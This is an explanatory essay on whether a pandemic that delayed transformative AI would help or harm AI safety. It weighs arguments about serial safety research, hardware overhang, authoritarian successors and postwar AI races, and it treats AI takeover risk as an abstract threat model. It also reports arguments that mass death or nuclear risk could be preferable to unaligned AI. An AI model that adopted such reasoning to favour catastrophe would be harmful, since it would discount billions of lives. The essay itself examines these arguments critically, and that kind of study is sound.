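# Would a mass-mortality pandemic that delayed transformative AI help or harm AI safety?

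## The question and the cases it covers

A pandemic that killed a large share of humanity would interrupt the development of artificial intelligence. Many researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction, so people who worry about both dangers have asked how the first would affect the second. *Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, a short post on an internet forum in the 2020s, states the question about as precisely as anyone has. In its scenario, engineered diseases bring down the present civilisation within the decade, but humanity survives because enough people happen to be immune to each disease. Many states collapse, and AI is set back by decades. The question is whether this dark age averted a far worse catastrophe, in which the old civilisation would have destroyed humanity with AI it could not control, or only delayed that catastrophe by a century or so. The author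 also worries that the survivors might eventually build AI that does as they wish, but hold values so foreign to the present that much of what people now care about would be lost.

The post drew no comments. Other writers had already addressed parts of the question, mostly in work on economic growth, nuclear war and how charitable funders should divide their money. Little of that work is about pandemics. Nuclear war is the more common example, but it is an imperfect substitute because bombs destroy factories, power stations and data centres, while a disease leaves them intact with fewer people to run them.

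Delaying advanced AI does not by itself avert its dangers. If the survivors' descendants build it with the same skill and in the same hurry, they will face the same dangers later. A delay helps only if whoever eventually builds it does so more safely than people would have on the present course, and by enough to outweigh everything else that might go wrong in the meantime.

The pandemic is a disaster whatever the answer. It kills at least hundreds of millions of people, and no benefit to a later generation undoes those deaths. The open question is how the survivors would fare when they later built AI.

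### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition is based on the AI's effects and does not specify how intelligent it must be. Older texts often use the terms "artificial general intelligence", which matches people across most tasks, or "superintelligence", which far exceeds them. Either would almost certainly be transformative.

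Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. AI safety is the broader work of preventing catastrophe from advanced AI through technical research and governance, including laws, treaties and companies' own rules. Much of that work aims to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They have not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect.

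An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. In 2015, Nick Beckstead of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy pointed out that the formal definition leaves open whether a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people is existential, because that depends on what happens afterwards. For example, a pandemic that killed 90 per cent of humanity would not qualify if the survivors' descendants recovered everything, while one that killed 5 per cent would qualify if it led to a permanent global tyranny.

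A setback is a loss of people, wealth or technology that postpones transformative AI. A collapse is a setback in which a society loses the ability to make most industrial technology. If humanity survives a setback for long enough, transformative AI arrives later, in a delayed transition. A delayed transition after a collapse is a second attempt, because people would have to develop advanced AI all over again.

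Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically permanent. Past tyrannies have ended through rebellion, foreign invasion or the tyrant's death. The fear is that a regime with advanced AI might survive all of these.

### Three severities

A mass-mortality pandemic is one that kills at least several per cent of humanity but leaves survivors. This range is so wide that an argument that holds at one end may fail at the other. Three cases mark out the range. Beckstead collected the estimates of historical death tolls in the table, and the last column shows how many people would die if the same share of today's population of about 8.3 billion were killed.

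| Severity | Historical comparison | Estimated deaths at the time | The same share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few per cent of humanity | Influenza pandemic of 1918 | 50–100 million: 3–5% of the world | 250–415 million |
| About a third of a large region | Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million: 30–60% of Europe, 17–45% of the world | About 250 million if a third of Europe alone died; 2.8 billion if every region lost a third |
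| 90% or more, with collapse | None | None | At least 7.5 billion, leaving 830 million or fewer |

The figures for 1918 are towards the high end of the estimates, which start at just over twenty million deaths, or nearer 1 per cent of the people then alive. Even on the higher figures, the influenza killed a similar share of people to the two world wars, for which Beckstead gives 1 to 4 per cent and 2 to 4 per cent. So the mildest of the three cases has a rough precedent in the industrial age, and industrial civilisation survived it.

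The Black Death is a weaker guide. Its worldwide toll is uncertain by a factor of nearly three, and it struck farming societies centuries before the rapid technical progress that a modern pandemic would interrupt. It can show how losing a third of the population affected wages, rulers and religious minorities, but not how the same loss would affect a chip factory that depends on suppliers in a dozen countries. Where the deaths occur also matters. A third of today's Europeans is about 250 million people, no larger a share of humanity than influenza killed in 1918 on the estimates above, but losing them could break states and industries that would survive the same number of deaths scattered across the globe. For AI, the most important places are the few that design advanced chips, make them and train the leading systems on them.

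No recorded event resembles the most severe case. It would leave 830 million survivors, about the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century, but they would have libraries, ruins and a memory of what had been possible. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) considers a disaster of nearly this size, a nuclear winter that leaves fewer than a billion people alive. Mass death and collapse don't always occur together. A country that kept its borders shut might preserve its industry while most of the world died, and a much smaller death toll might cause collapse if it fell on the people who run power grids and ports. The most severe case includes both because only a collapse would force a second attempt.

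The best-known estimates of how likely disasters of these sizes are come from the Global Catastrophic Risks Survey of 2008, and are old and informal. Brian Tomasik's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) reproduces them. For the largest engineered pandemic before 2100, the median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance of more than a million deaths, 10 per cent for more than a billion and 2 per cent for extinction. For natural pandemics, the medians were 60 per cent, 5 per cent and 0.05 per cent.

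These figures are guesses, and the lowest threshold, which Covid-19 has since passed, is far below anything that would count as mass mortality. A billion deaths, about 12 per cent of people now living, would fall between the first two severities. The ordering is more trustworthy than the numbers. Respondents thought a billion deaths five times as likely as extinction for an engineered disease, and a hundred times as likely for a natural one. Beckstead also judged a pandemic of either kind much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. If that is right, a mass-mortality pandemic would probably leave survivors, so the assessment has to include what they would do with AI.

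### Two measures of safety

People who ask whether a delay would make AI "safer" may be asking about the chance of AI takeover, or about who controls advanced AI, and with what values, if no takeover occurs.

Avoiding AI takeover doesn't guarantee a good future. An aligned system does what its developers and users intend, whether or not their intentions are decent, so a dictatorship with perfectly obedient AI would have avoided takeover and might still be one of the worst possible futures. A pandemic could even reduce the risk of takeover while putting worse people in power, or do the reverse. Suppose a single authoritarian state emerges from the pandemic with no serious rival. It has no one to race against, so it can develop AI slowly and test it thoroughly, which lowers the chance of takeover, but a handful of people then have unchecked power over everyone else. If several democracies survive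 instead, poor and frightened of one another, better governments hold power, but each has a reason to rush AI development, which makes takeover more likely.

How much weight the second measure deserves is disputed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok principle holds that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming priority for anyone trying to improve humanity's long-term prospects. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that this principle depends on an unstated assumption that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If that were true, avoiding existential catastrophe would be almost all that mattered. But if many futures fall in between, the values, institutions and distributions of power that become locked in also matter a great deal. A setback that did not change the chance of takeover but put worse rulers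 in control of AI could then be a very large loss, even if it fell short of an existential catastrophe.

Some of the apparent disagreement among writers on catastrophe and AI arises because they measure different things. Tomasik sets extinction aside and judges a disaster mainly by its effect on cooperation between countries and between people with different values. OscarD asks about democracy and moral attitudes after a collapse. Beckstead considers the whole long-run future, so his judgement includes both measures. The "New Dark Age" post also recognizes the difference, since it ends with the worry that survivors might succeed at alignment and still lose much of what matters.

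### Four answers

The literature contains four answers to the main question. The first is that delay would help. Its best-known statement is Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), which is about slow growth, not disaster ("FAI" stands for "friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the benefit of delay depend on how large the risk from AI is compared with all other risks. The second answer is the opposite, that a damaged world would handle AI worse, and its main texts are Tomasik's essay, first written in February 2013, and Beckstead's, from 2015. Third, a few people doubt that even a great disaster would delay AI by much, mostly in forum comments about nuclear war. Fourth, others hold that nobody can know whether the effect would be good or bad, and OscarD, posting in March 2026,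 comes close to that position on the narrower matter of values and institutions. The 2013 and 2015 texts were written when AI could do very little of what it does now, so Yudkowsky, Tomasik and Beckstead were picturing a setback that struck long before the technology was near.

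## The case that a delay would help

The idea that a disaster might give people more time to prepare for AI is almost as old as online discussion of AI risk. In the early years of LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, one commenter wrote that a nuclear war or another catastrophe short of extinction would probably reduce existential risk overall, though it made them unhappy to say so. They reasoned that people would have more time to think about preventing extinction while they rebuilt society. The commenter added that trying to start a war for this reason was probably not a winning strategy.

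Another participant expected a nuclear war to do much more harm, by making people think less clearly, than the extra time would do good. This participant argued that people could do little useful thinking about a distant technology until someone had a credible research programme for building it, because the number of possible designs was astronomically large. More time would help with preparation that did not depend on the design, such as learning to predict how governments behave. Someone else predicted that religious extremists would take over and would either deny that humanity could die out or regard preventing extinction as blasphemy.

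The point about distant technology is weaker now because researchers have capable AI systems to examine. A pandemic today would give people time to think about something they had already seen. The doubt about clear thinking is as strong as before.

Nobody in the exchange explained why extra time would help safety research more than it would help the people building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky, who also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered an explanation in his 2013 post on slower economic growth.

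### Work that more people cannot speed up

Yudkowsky assumed that the future depended mainly on whether someone learned to build aligned AI before someone built powerful AI without knowing how to align it. He thought the most likely cause of failure was that safety required a long chain of discoveries. Researchers needed a theory of how an AI could keep improving itself without its goals changing, and they might also fail to find a way to give it the right goals in the first place. Work like this is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, so doubling the number of researchers does not halve the time.

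Yudkowsky thought unsafe AI was easier to speed up than safety theory. Its builders could combine many pieces that separate teams had developed in parallel, and could use raw computing power to make up for some of what they did not understand. Economic growth brings more researchers, more money and faster computers, which speed up parallel work more than work that must be done in sequence. Growth therefore speeds up unsafe AI more than safety theory, and slower growth delays unsafe AI more. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer unsafe AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035. He acknowledged that growth also funds safety research and produces more geniuses who might work on it, but replied that it does the same for the rest of AI research.

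Nate Soares, MIRI's president, later illustrated the idea with a made-up example in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). In his example, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel by separate people, in five-year projects. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many researchers join. If advanced AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for those four problems, even if the same research completes all 900 parallel person-years.

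The same arithmetic gives a condition for a setback to help. Let S be the length in years of the longest chain of safety research, and T the number of years until dangerous AI on the present course. Let D be the delay the pandemic causes, and L the years of safety research it costs, because researchers stop work or because survivors have to rediscover what they lost. The research finishes in time if

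T + D − L ≥ S

If safety research requires a 25-year chain of work and dangerous AI is ten years away, a 20-year delay gives the research time to finish, provided the pandemic sets it back by no more than five years. If the chain takes 60 years, the same delay only postpones the failure, and if it takes five, the research would finish in time without a delay.

On these figures, the number of researchers matters little. Forty people working for 25 years would supply the 1,000 person-years, with four on the serial problems and 36 on everything else. In what Soares considers a more realistic version, only a tenth of the people do the parallel work correctly, and only half the time, so that work would need 720 people instead of 36. A pandemic could kill most people on Earth and still leave enough survivors to train a group of that size, if they had the food and teachers and wanted to do it.

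Soares calls this a toy model, but he does think alignment lacks serial time more than anything else. In his reading of history, technical fields often build on subtly wrong concepts until a new generation replaces them, one trained in the flawed framework but young enough to see past it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he thinks five years will be far too short, however many people join. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* magazine in 2023 that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. Few events could delay AI by thirty years, but a lasting worldwide ban could, and a catastrophe on the scale of the worst pandemics might.

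### Replies to the argument

Several readers of the 2013 post objected that if the world does half as much safety research each year and half as much of every other kind of AI research, the two finish in the same order, only later. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky seemed to assume that everyone's productivity would fall except his own. A partial answer is that although a poorer economy has fewer researchers and slower computers, a mathematician in it can still think as fast as before, so a year of stagnation is still a full year for serial work. This is reasonable for a mild slump in which mathematicians keep their jobs, but not for hardship that stops them working too.

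Katja Grace, who later ran large surveys of AI researchers, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought he had the effect of growth backwards. If the economy grows but the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. Self-driving cars, for instance, give a researcher more hours to think. The researcher then completes more of the chain before retiring and handing it to a novice, so growth makes research more serial. In Grace's view, growth lets people do more in a given time, which is more like slowing time down than speeding it up. Whether her argument holds depends on what the extra wealth buys. If it gives the same researchers more hours, Grace is right, but if it mostly buys more chips and more AI developers, Yudkowsky's account fits better. Yudkowsky observed in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) that customers want more AI chips than Nvidia, the leading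 maker, has to sell, so a good deal of recent wealth has clearly gone into computing power.

Other readers doubted that safety research was unusually serial. One thought the case was stronger for chip-making, where companies had already spent so much that the remaining progress had to come in sequence, while safety research had so little funding that plenty of parallel work must remain. Another noted that institutions such as peer review already let people divide work that looks serial.

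Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that the contrast can also change over time. Useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means of dividing and coordinating the work and combining the results. Teams of AI agents, such as those Anthropic has developed, improve the second. Better coordination might therefore let people work in parallel on safety research that once had to be done in sequence, while the builders of powerful AI might reach a limit on how many workers they can use. Yudkowsky wrote in 2026 that AI research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, and that shutting down 5 per cent of it would delay superintelligence by less than 5 per cent. This does not contradict his 2013 argument, which requires only that unsafe AI can use extra people better than safety research can. But on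 his current view, a pandemic that killed one AI researcher in twenty would gain very little time.

The longest reply came from Paul Christiano, who later became one of the best-known alignment researchers. He thought Yudkowsky was relying on a long list of doubtful claims:

- Whether AI is friendly matters more to the future than anything else.
- Such AI will arrive quite soon, and relevant work is already under way.
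- The outcome depends mainly on whether researchers have a theory of stable goals.
- The main difficulty in finding that theory is its serial depth.
- An extra 1 per cent of economic activity this year has a noticeable effect on how parallel the relevant research is.

Christiano thought no one could justify giving any of these more than a 50 per cent chance, and he put the chance that all of them were true at less than 1 per cent. Even if they were all true, he thought growth would do little harm. Growth also speeds up most things people are trying to do, such as improving education and government, but it speeds up wars and accidents less. A faster-growing world would therefore have fewer wars before it reached any given technology.

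Yudkowsky called this an "unpacking fallacy", arguing that anyone can make an event look impossible by dividing one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. Listing everything that supposedly had to happen first would have made a moon landing look impossible too. He said it did not matter whether AI would come soon, since even eighty years might be too short, and he merged the two claims about theory, which left three claims. He gave odds of between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 that AI would decide the future, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that safety was the more serial kind of work, and at least 10 to 1 that growth affected AI research. Even the lowest of these odds give a combined probability of about one-half, more than fifty times Christiano's figure. Christiano replied that most events that look unlikely when unpacked really were unlikely beforehand, including those that happened,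 and that arguments that do not rely on a detailed story can be much stronger.

Neither had data, and later events partly support both sides. Developers now build powerful AI much as Yudkowsky expected. They use enormous amounts of computing power to run a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, and they don't understand what the numbers do. But much safety research now consists of experiments on existing models. Soares's rule of thumb is that research is easier to divide among people when it is closer to observing how current systems behave. By that rule, these experiments are less serial than the theory of stable goals that Yudkowsky had in mind.

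### From a slump to a pandemic

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about small changes in the rate of growth. A pandemic could delay AI by much longer, so Christiano's objection that the effect was tiny does not apply. His objection that growth has many other effects is stronger here, because a pandemic would change nearly everything at once. Yudkowsky had admitted that the main weakness of his argument was that faster growth ought to have many good side effects, which together might outweigh the one harm he had identified. Likewise, the bad side effects of mass death might outweigh the benefit of a delay.

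His question also left out disasters. He asked whether safety research would be better placed if the world had reached its present level of development sooner or later than it did, and said he was not asking whether the present world would be stronger and wiser if it were poorer. When war came up, he replied that moderately slower growth does not obviously cause world wars, and that war differs from poverty in many ways. His post is therefore no evidence that he would have expected a mass-mortality pandemic to help.

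The premise about computing power changes most when a pandemic, rather than a slow economy, causes the delay. In a slow economy, companies make fewer and slower computers. A pandemic leaves existing computers intact, so it may create a hardware overhang, unused computing power that lets AI advance abruptly once development resumes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists such an overhang, along with war, among the things that could make AI more dangerous. In 2013, one commenter imagined the opposite situation, in which Charles Babbage managed to build his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. People would have started programming long before they had powerful machines, and work on safety might have started earlier too. The most useful delay would hold back hardware while people went on thinking, but a pandemic would kill many of those people and leave the hardware usable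 until it wore out.

On Grace's reasoning, a pandemic could either hinder or favour serial work. Survivors who had to grow their own food would have fewer hours for research, and novices would more often have to take over from researchers who died early. But if a disease killed a third of the population and left the farms, libraries and machines intact, each survivor would have more of these resources. If society still functioned, the smaller number of researchers might then each get more done.

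The best argument for delay is that AI development and theoretical safety research need different resources. The most advanced AI needs huge data centres and a steady supply of new chips, while theoretical safety research needs a few dozen or a few hundred trained people with libraries and enough food. A pandemic might disrupt the chip supply for decades without closing every university. AI development would then nearly stop while theory continued at a reduced pace, and D would be much larger than L. Because the two would slow by different amounts, this also answers the objection that a general slowdown would leave their relative pace unchanged.

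That argument works only for pandemics within a certain range of severity. If a few per cent of humanity died, chip-making would probably recover quickly, and safety researchers would gain little time. If 90 per cent died and civilisation collapsed, the delay could be immense, but theorists would have to spend their days on food and shelter, and their successors might not know that the problem existed. The lost research might offset almost all of the delay. For a pandemic between these extremes to help, it would have to damage industry badly and scholarship only slightly. That could happen, but nobody could count on it, since universities depend on the same power grids, farms and public order as factories.

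Even if the research community survived largely intact, a delay might help only a little. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that the years that count are those between people's understanding the basic shape of advanced AI and its becoming far more capable than humans. If so, a pandemic now would be better timed than one in 2010, because it would lengthen that period. But the commenter guessed that each doubling of the period might be worth only 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future, so stretching it from ten years to forty would be worth 1 to 2 per cent. This is one person's intuition, but if it is about right, a pandemic that raised the chance of some other existential catastrophe by two or three percentage points would cancel the whole benefit.

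### Survivors and extinction

Another argument for delay doesn't depend on research. If AI would kill everyone, a catastrophe that prevented it and left survivors would be less bad. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in a 2023 *TIME* article. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. He also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should be "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that countries with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of such an exchange to enforce the ban.

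He went further in a Twitter post. Someone had asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent advanced AI. According to another LessWrong user's account of the post, Yudkowsky replied that enough people should survive, close enough together, to form a viable reproductive population with room to spare, and that they should have a sustainable food supply. As long as that was true, there was "still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the post because he worried that people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

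Vice reported, in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear attacks on countries that would not stop their AI research. Yudkowsky denied this, saying he had proposed destroying an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He said the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him, and in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he called it one of the great triumphs of the period since the Second World War. He also rejected unlawful violence against AI companies as both wrong and useless, since other researchers and companies would carry on the work. He thought a partial interruption would mean that everyone died slightly later, and that only a law that applied everywhere could prevent extinction.

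The LessWrong user who reported the deleted post agreed that Yudkowsky had not advocated a first strike. But the user distinguished between running some risk of nuclear war to enforce a ban, as states already do when they rely on deterrence, and preferring an actual nuclear war to the creation of advanced AI. The *TIME* article supports the first position, while the deleted post supports the second, if the account of it is accurate.

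The preference also depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone. If the chance is 99 per cent, a catastrophe improves humanity's prospects as long as it leaves the survivors and their descendants with better than a 1 per cent chance of a good long-term future. If the chance is 20 per cent, they would need better than an 80 per cent chance, after the deaths of billions and with advanced AI still to come. One critic of the article made a similar point, saying that the plan made sense for someone who thought doom more than 99 per cent likely and was insane for someone who put it below 20 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares have since argued at book length that doom is close to certain. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged their central thesis unproven because the risk of extinction depends on three open questions.

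Near-certainty of failure is also a weak reason to expect a setback to help. If alignment is so difficult that the present civilisation will almost surely fail at it, the survivors' descendants will probably fail too when they build AI. They would do better only if today's failure came mainly from a lack of time and they used the extra time well. So the comparison between survivors and extinction still depends on the serial argument, or on a reason to think that the descendants would never build such AI or would agree to ban it.

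The argument also assumes that people who do not yet exist matter a great deal. To someone who cared only about people alive today, a pandemic that killed 90 per cent of them would be nine-tenths as bad as extinction. Most of the survivors would die before a delay of several decades ended, so what AI did afterwards would not affect them.

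## The case that a damaged world would handle AI worse

A pandemic that delayed transformative AI would also change who built it. People who expect the delay to do harm mostly think today's world is better placed to handle a dangerous technology than the world after a pandemic would be. Beckstead stated this view most fully in his 2015 essay for Open Philanthropy. He was replying to people who thought a disaster short of extinction would hardly matter in the very long run, because humanity would recover and carry on much as before. AI was only one of his examples, but his few sentences about it contain most of the arguments later writers have made.

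### Progress that nobody can fully explain

Beckstead starts from the last few centuries, when technology and incomes grew faster than ever before. Over the same period, democracy spread, states abolished slavery, women and minorities won rights, and violence per person fell to its lowest level in history. He knew of no other period like it, and he found that scholars disagreed about what caused it.

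Most researchers had asked why the Industrial Revolution began in Europe and not in Asia, but few had asked why it happened at all. Historians and economists gave conflicting answers when asked that question. David Christian, who studies history on the longest timescales, thought that some general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable for a species that could pass so much knowledge between generations. As evidence, he said that four parts of the world with little contact between them had developed along similar lines at different speeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought that industrialisation depended on a peculiar scientific culture in Europe, whose members questioned authority, ran experiments and tried to put their discoveries to use. He thought that no country would ever have developed computers or antibiotics without it.

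If Mokyr is right, survivors of a collapse who lost their scientific culture might never build AI again. That would keep them safe from AI takeover, but permanent stagnation could itself be an existential catastrophe. If Christian is right, survivors would eventually rebuild AI, and the worst case for AI safety is that technology returns almost automatically but decent government does not.

There is some reason to expect that technology would recover without liberal democracy. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that technology is more inevitable than democracy, because countries in conflict must improve their technology or lose. He cites China as a technologically advanced country that is not a democracy. A commenter on *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* thought survivors might well develop much the same technologies as before, and faster, because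 they would know what they were aiming at, but was much less confident that liberal democracy or concern for people in other countries would return.

Tomasik also cites an opposing theory. In *Why Nations Fail*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries in which a small group exploits everyone else can grow only while they are well behind the technological frontier. To grow further, they need institutions that include most people. If so, the first countries to reach advanced AI should tend to be fairly open ones. But this protection may fail when survivors are rebuilding. With old textbooks and machines to copy, they would be catching up with a frontier their ancestors had already reached, which is now close to transformative AI. A dictatorship might get most of the way to transformative AI by copying.

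Beckstead compares humanity to someone who wants a sapling to grow into a great redwood but has little experience with saplings and does not know how they work. Suppose the sapling loses 40 per cent of its branches, or goes without water for 20 per cent longer than ever before. Even if the owner knew that it would survive, they could not be confident that it would reach its full height. The disasters that industrial civilisation has survived offer some reassurance about the mildest pandemics, but almost none about more severe ones.

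The analogy supports uncertainty more than pessimism. An owner who does not understand saplings can't rule out that pruning helps. To conclude that a shock would probably do harm, we must also assume that the sapling is already growing unusually well, so that most changes would be for the worse. Beckstead believes the present world is doing unusually well by historical standards. But his evidence about slavery and incomes does not settle whether it is also doing well by the standard that matters here, its ability to build advanced AI safely.

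### How the damage would reach AI

Beckstead describes science as something like a craft that needs enough scientists with unwritten know-how, enough talented students to learn it from them, people who can turn discoveries into technology, and institutions to fund the work. Most innovative science happens in a fairly small number of places, so a pandemic that hit those places especially hard could stall progress for decades or end it. People could keep using and spreading existing technology, including weapons, after losing the ability to invent more. In the meantime, an authoritarian regime might take root, or a culture hostile to openness and equality might become dominant.

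A stall of this kind would delay AI, which is what the first camp hopes for. Beckstead worried about what would happen when the stall ended. Under the heading "irrevocable technological mistakes", he wrote that the risk from misaligned superintelligence would be much higher if "less capable and thoughtful scientists in a violence-prone world" built it for an authoritarian regime than if highly capable scientists built it in open societies. He thought the same about genetic enhancement and geoengineering. Humanity may get only one chance at each of these choices, and he wanted people to make them in the best possible circumstances.

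This scenario combines three changes that need not occur together: worse scientists, a more violent world and a more authoritarian government. Worse scientists would take longer to build superintelligence, but they would still be dangerous if building it takes less skill than controlling it. That is plausible, because developers already build powerful systems that they do not understand. Survivors who inherited the methods and some of the hardware might build such systems with even less understanding.

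Authoritarian government is plainly bad on the second measure of safety, but its effects on the risk of takeover are mixed. A dictator without rivals could develop AI slowly. But outsiders find it hard to check what a closed state is doing, and its own scientists may be afraid to report that a project is going wrong. Beckstead mentions that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers on a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War. A secret AI programme of that size would have few of the outside critics who now examine the leading companies' systems.

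### Three arguments for a silver lining

Beckstead briefly answered each of three arguments he had heard that a catastrophe might improve humanity's long-term prospects. He judged that they were outweighed, but admitted that he had not fully explained this judgement and that it would be hard to justify formally.

One argument is that a disaster might serve as a warning, leading survivors to prepare better for something worse. A reply is that people draw narrow lessons. Advocates of pandemic preparedness often cite the 1918 influenza, but hardly anyone treats it as a warning about nuclear weapons. Similarly, survivors of a new pandemic would invest in vaccines and disease surveillance but might give no more thought to AI than before. This seems right for a natural disease, but it is less convincing if survivors believed that AI had helped someone create the disease, because AI would then be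 part of the lesson.

The second argument is that modern progress is harmful on balance, for example because of its effects on the environment, inequality and traditional cultures, so interrupting it might be good. Beckstead thought that progress was clearly beneficial overall, and that people could correct many of its faults with far less harm than a catastrophe would cause. Even someone who disagreed with him would need a further reason to think that opponents of modern progress would handle AI well.

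The third argument, which is close to Yudkowsky's, is the serious one for this subject. A catastrophe might set industry back further than science and society, leaving humanity more mature when it reached advanced AI. Beckstead replied that it is very hard to prepare for such a technology decades in advance, because nobody knows what work it will need or what work others will leave undone. He expected preparation to become much easier as the technology approached. He thought the character of the people and institutions in charge would matter whatever form the technology took, so he expected worse people and institutions to add more risk than extra time would remove.

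The first part of that reply is weaker now than it was in 2015, because researchers now have capable systems to examine. If a pandemic held AI near its present level for ten years, those years would fall in the period when Beckstead expected preparation to be easiest. By his reasoning, they should be worth far more than ten years added in 2015.

That holds only if the survivors are still close to building advanced AI. After a collapse they would again be decades or more away from it, and unless they kept today's research they would know little about what to prepare for. So Beckstead's point about early preparation still applies to the most severe pandemics. It is now much weaker for pandemics that stop the chip factories but leave laboratories working, and the argument for delay is strongest in those same cases.

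The second part, about people and institutions, has held up better, but it now requires a more specific comparison. In 2015 the builders of superintelligence were hypothetical, but today one can name the companies and governments that will probably build it if nothing stops them, and ask whether unknown successors would be more careful. The answer depends heavily on how well one expects the present builders to do. If they have a 10 per cent chance of causing an AI takeover, successors could raise the risk by up to 90 percentage points but lower it by at most 10. If the present chance is 95 per cent, successors could raise it by at most 5 points but lower it by up to 95. This explains much of the disagreement between Beckstead and Yudkowsky. Someone who thinks the present course is nearly hopeless has little reason to fear that worse people will take over. But as with the case for delay, they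 still need a reason to think the successors would succeed.

### War and haste

Tomasik reached a similar conclusion by a different route. His main concern is suffering, including any that advanced AI might cause to minds it created. He thinks the best protection is compromise, in which people with different values agree on a cautious design that gives each of them some of what they want. If countries instead raced to build whatever worked, he thought the future might be 10, 100 or even 1,000 per cent worse. These figures are guesses, and their wide range reflects his uncertainty about the size of the effect.

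Tomasik argued that a catastrophe would cause dislocation, which would make war more likely, and that war would make countries hurry to build AI. He based the last step on nuclear weapons, which countries had always developed because of international conflict. The United States employed more than 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project during the Second World War and spent about $26 billion in 2013 dollars, while Germany worked on a bomb that it never finished. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed in the Cold War. India built its weapons after conflict with China, Pakistan after its defeat by India in 1971, and Israel because of its wars with its neighbours. In his view, war makes governments pay to develop technology faster, take more risks to get it first, and become too hostile to cooperate.

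All three would make AI more dangerous, and the first would also shorten the delay. Safety research might also lose years if governments moved its researchers to weapons work. Tomasik expected AI to arrive sooner in a new cold war than in peacetime, and compared this to the expansion of scientific education during the Space Race. If a cold war followed the pandemic, AI might therefore arrive not much later than on the present course, and countries would trust each other less when it did.

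The weakest part of the argument is the claim that catastrophe leads to war. Tomasik says that disasters of all kinds seem likely to increase the risk of war, but he does not show that pandemics have done so, and he recommends further work on which disasters are most likely to destroy cooperation. A disease that killed a third of every army might leave governments unable or unwilling to fight. But it might also make war more likely by leaving one country much weaker than a neighbour that wanted its territory.

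The nuclear comparison has limits too. A rich country ran the Manhattan Project, and the enemy could not reach its factories. A war that destroyed or blockaded the few places that make advanced chips would slow AI down everywhere. War speeds up AI only where enough industry survives to develop it, so the argument fits milder pandemics best. After a societal collapse, an AI race might be impossible for generations, although rivalry between the states that eventually emerged could start one later.

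Tomasik also assumed that governments would build advanced AI or control whoever did, because no military would leave something so powerful alone. Instead, companies have built the leading systems and compete hard with one another, which he did say could be risky. The present course therefore already includes a race, and a war after a pandemic would replace it with a different and probably worse one. The harm is the difference between the two races, which is smaller than the difference between a race and the cautious cooperation that Tomasik hoped for.

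### The benefits Tomasik considered

Tomasik took the possible benefits of catastrophe more seriously than Beckstead did, and listed several. People who have suffered may care more about the suffering of others. Survivors with less oil and metal might build more democratic societies, since some political scientists think natural resources encourage repression, though others have found the opposite. A few people think more authoritarian government would help, because it could enforce safety rules and get rivals to cooperate.

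A common enemy can also bring people together. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, two hostile groups of campers began to cooperate when they had to solve a shared problem. After the Second World War, governments founded the United Nations to prevent another such war. Tomasik called this possibility "inoculation", but he thought the opposite effect was usually stronger. He wrote that wars lead to more wars, and that the Second World War would not have happened without the First. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any survivors who rebuilt civilisation and settled space would have had to learn to cooperate, and so might be more peaceful than people are now. Tomasik answered that they might instead keep order through dictatorship, or through intense loyalty only to their own group.

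He did not take a side on the value of extra time, the benefit that matters most to the case for delay. A poorer world might have more time to reflect on dangerous technology, but a richer one might become wise faster, monitor new technology better, have more people free to think about such questions and suffer less social hostility. "The net sign of all of this is very unclear," he wrote. His case that catastrophe would do harm depends instead on war and the loss of cooperation, so someone could accept all of it and still agree with Yudkowsky that safety research needs more years.

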